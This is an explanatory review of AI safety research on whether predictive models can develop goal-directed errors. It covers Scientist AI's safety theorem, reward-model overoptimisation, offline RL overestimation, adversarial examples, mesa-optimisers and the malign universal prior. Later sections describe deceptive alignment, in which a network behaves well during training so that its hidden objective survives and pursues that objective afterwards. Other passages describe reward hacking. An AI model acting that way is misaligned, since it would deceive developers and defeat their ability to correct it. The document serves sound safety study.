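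The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a set of initial beliefs and a fixed dataset. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for such a large set of statements, so the Predictor would only approximate them. A safety check called the guardrail would use the Predictor to estimate how much each answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and would withhold the answer if the increase was too large.

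Bengio and colleagues require the training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers may not reward, rank or select Predictors for the effects of their answers. Even keeping the version whose forecasts turned out best after release would break this rule. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers, and developers may include what happened after a release as ordinary data in a later training run.

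The paper defines this property mathematically and illustrates it with a point that moves left or right along a number line. The Predictor forecasts each step, and its published forecast affects where the point goes, much as a market forecast can move prices. Nothing in the prior beliefs distinguishes left from right, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat the two sides as mirror images. If it gives a step to the right a 70% chance when the point is at +3, it must give that step a 30% chance at −3. It therefore can't steer the point toward +5 from every position, because that would require giving a step to the right more than a 50% chance at both +3 and −3.

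The Predictor could still steer toward 0, which is its own mirror image. For example, forecasts of 30% at +3 and 70% at −3 satisfy the rule and pull the point toward 0. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also require the property only of the training process, because an individual Predictor may become lopsided by accident. Training must be no more likely to produce a Predictor that steers toward +5 than its mirror image, which steers toward −5.

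Scientist AI differs from existing language models in ways that limit how far the argument applies to them. Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor should not start from a pre-trained language model, and they describe what the data labelling must achieve but don't provide a finished method. Ordinary pre-training also scores predictions against fixed records, but it doesn't separate facts from claims this way, and it trains models to predict what people write.

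### What the theorem proves

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. If the limit were a doubling, for example, a Predictor that raised the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 would be dangerous.

They then group all possible Predictors by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when the network's parameters are random, before training. C is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a group. The theorem covers every moment during training:

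chance that training has produced a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one in a billion Predictors in each group is dangerous, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If training could raise the share a billionfold, the theorem's upper bound would be 100%, which is uninformative.

During training, the share of dangerous Predictors in a group is at most C times the initial share, which is at most R. The average over all groups therefore can't exceed C × R. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is simple algebra once they assume the limit C. How reassuring the result is depends on their reasons for expecting C and R to be small, and they say that neither can be calculated directly in practice.

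For R, they give the example of a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to make 100 wrong safety judgments for each of 100 users before a severe harm occurred. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be:

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

The paper includes this number only to give a sense of scale, and its theorem does not assume independence. If one Predictor in a thousand had a flaw that caused all 10,000 mistakes, the share of Predictors making all of them would be at least one in a thousand.

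An appendix models a Predictor's deviations from its target as an arrow, rather than as independent mistakes. The arrow lies in a space with roughly one dimension for each question the Predictor can answer, and in the simplest version it is equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions and 100 of them matter for the harm. On average, those 100 account for 1% of the arrow's squared length. If the harm requires them to account for 2%, the chance of harm is at most about 3 in a billion by the paper's formula. If it requires 5%, the chance is less than 1 in 10⁸⁹.

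These tiny probabilities come from the assumption that every direction is equally likely. Real networks can vary greatly in some directions with little effect on their loss. Bengio and colleagues note that dangerous Predictors may be much more common if harmful errors lie along such directions.

The paper argues that C is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points toward dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if a property it responds to, such as the steepness of the loss, happened to correlate with being dangerous. The paper suggests checking whether such properties predict which networks are dangerous, and searching groups of networks with similar loss for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

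The theorem also leaves out some harms. It measures danger by the probabilities that the data support, so it excludes dangers that the data don't reveal. A guardrail trained on data without strong storms, as one version of FourCastNet was, might underestimate every strong storm and still match its target. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by missing data. The argument also requires the target itself to be safe with the guardrail in place. They treat this as a separate assumption because many answers that each add little risk could together add a large one.

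### Trained networks are not random draws

These numbers are for random networks, whereas developers use trained ones. Grouping the networks by loss partly addresses this difference, because a random network with very low loss is already a good predictor. R therefore concerns how many good predictors are dangerous, as well as how many bad ones. But low-loss networks are so rare among random draws that nobody can collect a useful sample of them, so the argument relies on C to describe what training does.

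The difficulty is that a short rule can produce many errors at once. Suppose that the chance of a network learning a rule halves with every bit needed to describe it. Real training doesn't follow such an exact law, but networks do tend to learn simple features first. Specifying 10,000 yes-or-no errors one by one takes 10,000 bits, while a rule such as "approve whatever helps this company" might produce all of them and take only 200. The rule would be far more likely than 10,000 coincidences, though its chance would be only about 1 in 10⁶⁰. If there were only 20 errors, specifying them would take just 20 bits, so coincidence would be the more likely explanation.

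The 200-bit figure applies only if the network has to learn the whole rule from nothing. A network that predicts people may already have learned how someone would favour a company and hide it. If applying that knowledge to its own answers took only 10 more bits, the chance would be about one in a thousand. Nobody knows the real figure for any trained network, so we can't tell from the number of possible errors whether a network's errors serve a goal.

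Such a rule would also have to survive training. If it changed answers to questions like those in the training data, it would raise the loss, and training would tend to remove it. It would therefore have to apply only where it didn't affect the loss. Specifying that restriction takes additional bits, unless the network already distinguishes those situations for another reason.

### Counting arguments on both sides

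People who expect AI to be dangerous have also used counting arguments. One is that a huge variety of goals would give an AI a reason to behave well in training and pursue its own ends later, while few goals match what developers intended, so training is more likely to produce one of the dangerous goals.

In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that similar reasoning would predict that networks can't generalise. Twenty new yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, and only one set is entirely correct. If every set were equally likely, a network would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting them all right, yet a well-trained network may do it routinely.

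The calculation is the same for 20 errors that serve a goal, so the objection also applies to counting arguments for safety. porby compares the possible inputs to a language model to a switch with 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, only one of which produces an AI that tries to cause the worst possible outcome. porby counts inputs, whereas Bengio and colleagues consider possible Predictors, but both arguments need a reason to think the dangerous cases aren't favoured.

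Defenders of the counting argument can reply by counting parameter settings instead of sets of answers, or by giving simple rules more weight. Many parameter settings may produce the same simple rule, which would help explain why networks generalise. This improves the argument, but its conclusion then depends on whether goal-directed rules are simple, which the two sides dispute.

Correct answers to new questions agree with one another because training rewarded correct answers to similar questions. Goal-directed errors would lack that cause, because predictive training doesn't reward errors for serving an outcome. The count is therefore useful only together with the first two steps, which give reasons to think that training doesn't make errors serve an outcome in some other way.

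### Learning by imitating people

An imitation learner is trained to do what a person would do in the same situation. Like a predictor, it receives no reward for the results of its actions. In *Imitation Learning Is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue that such systems are unlikely to cause human extinction.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) gives an informal reason for this view. A system that aims to imitate its mentor should mostly act only as the mentor would. The paper presents this as plausible but not formally established. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) adds mathematical limits on an imitator's error in an environment that doesn't reset. Without resets, the imitator can't start again after a mistake, so one mistake can lead to a situation the mentor never faced, where the imitator is more likely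 to make another.

In porby's argument, safety comes from broad data, but an imitator of one person is only as safe as that person, because it acts as if it has their goals. Its errors could still lack a goal of their own, meaning that its departures from the person's behaviour don't favour any outcome.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that predicting people has many of the same safety benefits as imitating them and would probably be more useful. It argues that there is no reason to think a pure imitator would become more capable than the people it imitates. A predictor could be asked what a more skilled person, perhaps one who doesn't exist yet, would write. Such a question takes the predictor further from its training data, where the loss constrains its errors less.

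### When a classifier's outputs become moves

Fornasiere and colleagues contrast a chess engine, which is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, with a classifier trained on log-likelihood, which isn't. Critics of Scientist AI reply that the difference may lie only in how people use the outputs. A network can learn to classify chess moves by quality. If a robot plays whichever move the network rates highest, the two together play to win, although the network hasn't changed.

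The critics are right about the combined system, and LawZero's researchers partly agree. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the software around a language model can make it goal-directed, and Bengio and colleagues say that a system containing their Predictor may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't. Someone who asks a predictor what code to run on a robot and then runs that code can't rely on the predictor's lack of goals for safety.

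This doesn't show that the network's errors favour winning. If the robot's owner rewired it to play the lowest-rated move, a network trained on fixed labels of move quality would give the same ratings as before, and the robot would start to lose. If developers had instead trained the network on the robot's wins, further training after the rewiring would teach it to give the best moves the lowest ratings. The ratings depend on how the robot uses them only in the second case.

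A more serious version of the objection is that a predictor's ordinary errors could have the same effect as a persistent goal. If the move classifier slightly overrates one opening, the robot will play it repeatedly, and someone watching might conclude that it wants to. An error and a goal would lead to different behaviour once opponents learn to beat that opening. A robot that relies on the fixed classifier will keep playing it and losing, while one that keeps training on its own wins will probably switch to another.

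## What happens when something searches for the errors?

Suppose a robot always plays the chess move that a classifier rates highest. Among equally good moves, it plays the one the classifier overrates most. The classifier's errors on the moves the robot plays are therefore mostly overestimates, not a random sample of all its errors.

Selection can also make forecasters whose errors are random useful to somebody. If a power company tests 100 of them over six days, it has a 79% chance of finding at least one whose errors all lead readers to buy more power. But the chosen forecaster's errors will still be random the following week, so the company has to keep selecting to keep benefiting.

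Adversarial pressure is any process that selects inputs, outputs or models by whether a predictor's error serves some goal. This can happen without an adversary. For example, a search for high scores selects overrated options as well as good ones, because the predictor scores both highly.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes what happens when people rank options by uncertain estimates and choose the top one. Suppose all the options are equally good, and a predictor's score for each is the true value plus an independent error drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s. The errors average to zero over all the options, but the top-scoring option usually has a large positive error.

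| Number of equally good options | Average overrating of the top-scoring option |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 100 | 2.51s |
| 1,000 | 3.24s |

For example, a company uses forecasts with a standard error of $2 million to compare 100 building sites that would each earn $10 million. If it picks the site with the highest forecast, that forecast will be about $15 million on average, and the site will earn about $5 million less than predicted.

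The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) gave figures for three options with s equal to 1. When the true values were one unit apart, the top-scoring option was overrated by 0.54 on average and was the best option 73% of the time. When they were three units apart, it was overrated by 0.07 and was the best option 98% of the time. The original paper had reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.

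An error that is the same for every option has no such effect, because the search exploits only differences in error between options. If a faulty instrument takes 8 points off every score, the same option still scores highest.

Training is such a search, because it selects parameters that do well on a sample of data. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) shows that a decision chosen to look best on a sample will, on average, look better there than it really is. The paper links this bias to overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but worse on new ones.

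### Why the search ends up outside the data

So far, every option has had the same amount of noise, but a predictor's errors are often larger outside its training data. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 equally good options are familiar, with a standard deviation of 1 in their errors, and the other ten are unfamiliar, with a standard deviation of 3. One of the ten unfamiliar options gets the top score about 78% of the time.

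If the predictor gave every unfamiliar option the average answer from its training data, as image classifiers sometimes do, none of those options would score highest. But a few exceptions are enough to change this, and a search can find them even if a random sample of unfamiliar inputs would contain none. Many searches can also construct new options, and so move further from the data whenever that raises the score.

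### Actions that nobody tried

Offline reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions using only a fixed record of what some other system did. Developers use it where trying out new actions would be slow, expensive or dangerous. The rule by which a system chooses actions is called its policy. A value network estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each situation, and a common method trains it toward this target:

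target = r + γ × (highest estimated value of any action in the next situation)

Here r is the reward just received and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The term in brackets is a search over actions, including actions that are not in the record.

Suppose ten untried actions are each really worth 10, and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will be about 13.1. With γ at 0.99, the target for the previous step is then about 3 too high. Training copies this error into the network, where it can raise the targets for still earlier steps.

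*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) shows how badly this can go. The experiment used DDPG, a standard algorithm, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to learn to hop. One agent collected a million steps of experience, and a second agent learned from that record without acting.

| Record given to the second agent | What happened |
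|---|---|
| Everything the first agent did while learning, with a lot of random exploration | The value estimates were very unstable and performance suffered |
| The same experience as the first agent, while both were learning | The second agent did much worse in every trial |
| The actions of a fully trained expert | The agent soon chose actions the expert hadn't taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn |

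In the second test, both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, but only the first could try the actions it overrated, get a disappointing reward, and lower its estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that errors on unfamiliar actions are "not necessarily positively biased", and that choosing the action with the highest estimate turns them into persistent overestimates.

Their remedy, BCQ, uses a second network to propose actions similar to those in the record. The agent may adjust these slightly and then takes the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ was the only method they tested that, on every task, matched or beat the system that had collected the data. One task used records from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time, and BCQ did much better than that expert. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found similar failures on Atari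 games, where existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had produced their data.

The problem is still central to the field. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives much the same explanation, that taking a maximum selects optimistic errors and the training rule spreads them. According to *SMAC* (2026), most current methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions, exclude unseen actions from the training targets, or lower the estimated value of unseen actions.

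### Answers that score too well

A reward model is a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A simpler method, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods search for answers that this predictor scores highly.

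In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far such a search can go before the answers get worse. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels and used the rest for testing. Finally, they searched for answers that the small models scored highly and checked those answers with the gold model.

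The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple formula:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the answers before and after the search, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000.

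With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25 nats and returns to zero at 25 nats. For any values of α and β, the gain falls back to zero at four times the divergence where it peaked.

The optimiser's curse alone can't explain this fall. If the small model's score were the true quality plus independent noise, both from bell curves, then:

expected quality above average = score above average × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

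If the two variances were equal, quality would rise half as much as the score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, longer answers might always be better among the training examples. A reward model that learned this rule would keep rewarding length even when the extra text made an answer worse.

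Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The experiment could not measure errors in human judgment, because the gold model's score was correct by definition.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how much extra data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their small reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested each model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt.

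They also derived a theoretical limit by treating answers as independent draws from a bell curve. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Once K exceeds log M, further search brings no more real improvement because the data don't contain enough information to identify better answers. More data help only slowly, and squaring the number of comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

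The measured peaks fitted this law closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model. A law in which the gain grows as log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the results for that reward model can't distinguish the two. A law in which the gain is proportional to M fitted much worse, at 0.571. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to picking the best of many random draws using noisy comparisons, which is very close to Smith and Winkler's original problem.

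Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning also described these methods well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same rise and fall as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

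### Small changes to a photograph

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. The changes to a photograph can be too small for a person to notice and still work, because they all push the network's score in the same direction.

Small colour photographs of the kind in CIFAR-10 consist of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a simplified classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. Raising or lowering each number by 0.01 at random typically moves the total by about 0.06. If an attacker instead raises the numbers with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, again by 0.01 each, the total moves by 3.07, about 55 times as far, even though the classifier is just as sensitive to each number as before.

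Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples often exploit patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs. People can't see these patterns, and a tiny change to the image can reverse them. Many researchers had previously regarded adversarial examples as meaningless quirks of trained networks.

To test this, the researchers slightly altered training photographs so that an ordinary network would put them in a new class, then relabelled them with that class. A photograph of a dog might now have the label "cat". To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. The researchers trained new networks on it and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

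| Training data | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal photographs from part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, every class given the label of another fixed class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence. If all the altered dogs are labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like to people will call normal dogs cats and score below 10%. A network can reach 43.7% only by learning the fragile patterns that the alterations added.

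This also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar photographs learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the altered photographs. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the types that had learned the most from those photographs.

Not every adversarial example uses such patterns, and the paper itself mentions some, constructed by another researcher, that don't. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes this distinction more explicit and calls examples that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights "adversarial bugs". So an attacker may use a real regularity in the data or an accident of training, and neither requires the network to prefer the wrong answer.

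### Whose goal do the errors serve?

In all three cases, the search finds errors in the direction it selects for. An attacker who wants a dog classified as a truck will find different errors in the same network than one who wants it classified as a cat. If a company searched for the building site with the lowest forecast, it would find one whose forecast was too low. The search affects only which inputs are chosen, since the predictor's output for any given input stays the same.

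The goal therefore comes from the search, and the errors reliably raise the number that the search maximises. The person who set up the search may not want that result. An attacker benefits from a misclassified photograph, but a company that builds on an overrated site loses money, and developers who wanted helpful answers get answers that merely score well.

Training a language model against a reward model adjusts the language model's parameters to produce answers that the reward model overrates. The language model might even come to pursue a wrong goal of its own. The reward model's parameters stay fixed during this training, so its errors are no more purposeful than before.

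Selection can also act on predictors themselves. The power company gained nothing lasting from choosing its lucky forecaster, because the errors of all 100 forecasters were pure chance. If one of them habitually exaggerated both heat and cold, the company would be more likely to choose that forecaster, whose errors would keep increasing power sales in later weeks. This is why the Scientist AI proposal forbids developers from choosing between predictors based on the effects of their answers.

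### Pessimism and ensembles

One remedy is to correct the scores before comparing them. Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods, which move an uncertain estimate toward the value expected before seeing it. The formula for expected quality gives the size of this correction. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1. A familiar option with noise of 0.5 scores 2 points above average, and an unfamiliar one with noise of 3 scores 7 points above. The formula multiplies the first score by 0.8 and the second by 0.1, which gives 1.6 and 0.7, so the familiar option is the better choice.

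*Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction for estimating a winner's value may differ from the best one for avoiding a badly wrong choice.

These corrections need a good estimate of the error on each option. Such estimates are hardest to get for unfamiliar options, where they matter most, because networks can be very confident far from their training data. Many methods therefore use a cruder form of pessimism. Conservative Q-learning, which *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on, penalises high values for out-of-distribution actions that the policy would choose. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead favours actions with low uncertainty when computing training targets.

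Pessimism can rule out unfamiliar options that are actually better. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which limited, properly controlled extrapolation improved on methods that avoided it. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) finds a similar trade-off when choosing between a language model's answers. Its method picks the highest-scoring answers when extreme scores are rare and chooses more cautiously when they are common.

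Developers can also train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this by using either the lowest score in the group or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, both methods prevented the fall in gold score in every test, while a plain average failed to prevent it when 25% of the training labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, both methods reduced the fall, but eliminating it also required a small penalty on KL divergence.

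But an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share, such as overrating long answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several failures of this kind. Ensembles whose members were pre-trained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but neither kind eliminated the failures. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also says that averaging can't fix shared errors.

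Fresh data can correct shared errors if people label the answers that the search has found. The reward model then gets the correction that an offline agent never gets. Gao and colleagues estimated that repeating this process would reduce the decline in quality, but not the part of the disappointment that comes from ordinary noise. They assumed, without having tested it, that each round behaves like the first.

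### Limits on distance, and when they fail

The remaining approach is to keep the search close to the data. BCQ proposes actions similar to those in the data, and RLHF usually subtracts a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty affected quality in the same way as stopping training early. It prevented some of the decline but didn't produce better answers at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

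A limit on KL divergence works well only if extreme errors are rare enough. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly with size than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with such errors, a language model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and being no more useful.

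A model can raise its average reward by very occasionally giving an enormously overrated answer. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³ in the original model. The table shows what happens if training raises that chance to 10/t, which adds at least 10 to the average reward.

| Size of error t | Original chance | New chance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | about 0.15 nats |
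| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | about 0.0003 nats |

The larger the error, the less often the model has to produce it, and the smaller the divergence. In the second row, the model behaves normally 99,999 times out of 100,000, so its answers are almost exactly as useful as before. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

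Capping the reward prevents this, but it can create a new error if large values are sometimes real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if the cap made that loss count the same as a moderate one.

They also checked two open reward models for heavy tails, using tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A direct search for overrated texts found nothing that would break the limit. Using the search's best text 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) still counts heavy-tailed errors among the known ways that RLHF can fail.

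Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty can make answers better without limit, but only if the errors are also independent of true quality. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiment, and Kwa and colleagues think this was probably because the errors were not independent.

Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers exactly, but its scores for ordinary answers are very noisy. The noise averages to zero, so the model is statistically unbiased at every level of quality. Yet if the noise is large enough, nearly all the highest scores will belong to ordinary answers with large upward errors, because excellent answers are even rarer. Kwa and colleagues conclude that limits on KL divergence can't by themselves explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

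## Could a pure predictor still develop goal-directed errors?

A search for overrated moves or building sites runs outside the predictor. Researchers have asked whether predictive training could produce errors that serve a goal without any outside search. The network might learn to search for ways to achieve a goal of its own, or give weight to an explanation of its data that contains agents who want to influence its users. Its forecasts might change the events they describe. An unusual prompt might lead a language model to write as a dangerous character.

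### A search inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, even though it reliably keeps water in a bottle, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for parameters with a low loss. If it finds a network that runs its own search, that network is an inner optimiser, which the paper calls a "mesa-optimiser". Its objective is whatever worked in training, which may not match the loss.

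The paper describes a hypothetical agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In training, an agent that looks for routes to red things would do just as well as one that looks for routes to doors. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it would walk competently to the red objects. Its mistakes would adapt to each new maze, unlike the straight lines and default answers of ordinary networks.

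Whether a predictor's inner search leads to goal-directed errors depends mainly on what the search scores. A network that predicts a strong chess player's moves might look ahead for moves that win, but only to predict that player, and the search has no role when the text is about cooking. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that any competent predictor probably has to plan how to use its limited computation, for example by modelling only the relevant parts of the world in detail. It accepts that this planning makes the predictor an inner optimiser "in some capacity". Neither the chess search nor the planning ranks predictions by their effects on the world, so neither would by itself produce goal-directed bias.

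### Behaving well until training ends

Training would normally weaken an objective that made predictions worse. Hubinger and colleagues describe one way such an objective could survive, which they call deceptive alignment. The network performs well in training so that training won't change its objective.

One example is an imaginary robot on a 3 × 3 grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as many times as possible. The robot makes five runs, and only the first two are used for training. If it goes to B in either of those, training replaces its objective with reaching A.

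| Strategy | Run 1 (training) | Run 2 (training) | Runs 3 to 5 (use) | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B immediately | B | A | A, A, A | 1 |
| Wait until training ends | A | A | B, B, B | 3 |

A robot that knows these rules does better by waiting. Hubinger and colleagues list three necessary conditions for this behavior: the objective must extend beyond the next parameter update, the network must have some model of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end.

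A language model could probably meet the second condition most easily, because its training text includes descriptions of how developers train language models. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about a stock forecaster that could work out its own situation from the data it receives on AI technology. The third condition requires only an expectation, which may be wrong.

The first condition is harder for a predictor to meet. According to the paper, long-lasting objectives are most plausible when training itself encourages them, for instance because actions in one episode permanently affect later ones. In pre-training, the network's predictions don't affect which document comes next, so a long-lasting objective would have to develop as a side effect of something else.

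Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment hypothetical, and the robot is a thought experiment, not a trained network. They also assume that a network with an inner search will have a coherent objective. They consider this assumption reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such an objective.

### Could a half-formed goal survive?

porby's reply concerns timing. A network needs considerable ability to recognise that it is in training and to work out which predictions it must leave alone. If a goal develops before that ability, it affects ordinary predictions, raises the loss and weakens. The goal would have to appear after the network became able to hide it, even though training had spent the whole time improving prediction.

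The *FAQ* describes what porby considers the likeliest way for this to happen:

1. Training finds a general-purpose search that is very useful for prediction and easy to point at a different target.
2. The network comes to use this search for a large share of its predictions.
3. The search becomes capable enough to represent the training process, but still aims only at prediction.
4. Its target changes from predicting the text to some other goal, with accurate prediction in training as a means to that goal. The change happens too quickly for training to reverse it.

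porby doubts that training tends toward such a search, that the target could change so fast, and that the changed network would still predict as well when its task had become more complicated. *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* adds that the inner optimiser would have to outperform every competing solution that training could find, including other inner optimisers that match the loss more closely.

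This reply works best against goals that grow gradually and affect ordinary predictions. The maze agent didn't need to conceal its goal, because looking for red things and looking for doors led to the same behaviour in every training maze. A predictor's inner objective could likewise agree with accurate prediction on all the training text and favour some outcome only on other text. Training wouldn't reward such an objective, but nobody has a good estimate of how unlikely it is.

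The network's design also matters. porby thinks inner goals would develop more easily in a system with a lot of room for computation between its input and output. The *FAQ* gives a deliberately extreme example, in which a network contains a simulated world whose inhabitants go on a years-long quest to produce each prediction. One of them might guess what the quest is for. A standard language model has much less room, because it has a fixed number of layers between one word and the next. Models that reason at length before they answer have more, but developers usually train that reasoning with rewards, and models trained this way are no longer pure predictors.

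Cohen and Hutter reach a similar conclusion about systems that learn by imitation. They examine six arguments that advanced imitation learners could cause human extinction, and consider each argument flawed and each scenario implausible. Most of the arguments involve a subroutine that takes over the system's behaviour to pursue its own goals.

### Agents inside an explanation

A stranger argument concerns an idealised predictor that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of its data. Each program's initial weight halves with every extra bit of length, and these weights are known as the universal prior, or the Solomonoff prior. The predictor discards programs that contradict the data so far and bases its forecasts on the rest. In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that these forecasts might be malign, meaning that they could serve somebody else's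 purposes.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes how people might use such a predictor. They give it a sequence of bits from a sensor and ask it to predict the next bits, which a person in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. An accurate prediction immediately gives them the result of that year of thinking, and they use it to make an important decision.

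Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that a short program can simulate a whole universe. Conway's Game of Life, for example, produces very complex patterns from a grid of cells and a few simple rules. Agents with preferences may evolve in some of these universes. If they work out that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior for an important decision, they can arrange for their universe to output the correct sensor data up to that point and something more useful to themselves afterwards. A passage discussed in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* suggests that they would choose their targets by how easily they could influence a prediction and how much they valued the result.

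Past accuracy wouldn't help, because programs that match the data equally well are weighted only by their length. Suppose an honest program takes 1,000 bits and the agents' program takes 990, and both match all the data so far. The agents' program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the honest one, so it determines 99.9% of the prediction. If it took 1,010 bits instead, its share would be about 0.1%. The agents' program might be shorter because an honest program has to specify both the laws of physics and which tiny part of the universe the sensor records, while the agents can work out the second part themselves.

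Errors of this kind would be fully goal-directed, because somebody would have chosen them to bring about an outcome, but the predictor itself would have no goal.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* argues that no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so the simulated agents could reason only about an approximation. They would need some reason to think that influencing the approximation also influences the exact prior. It also argues that simulating the predictor would be too slow. The predictor considers all programs, including the one that contains the agents, so their simulation would have to include a slower copy of their own universe. By the time that copy reached the moment of the prediction, the agents would have long since missed their chance to influence the prediction.

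According to the same post, a practical predictor would favour programs that run quickly. Suppose each doubling of running time also halves a program's weight. If the honest program takes 10¹² steps, it loses about 40 bits. If the agents' program takes 10³⁰ steps because it simulates a universe, it loses about 100. The agents' program then goes from a 10-bit advantage to a disadvantage of about 50 bits, which makes the honest program's weight roughly a quadrillion times larger.

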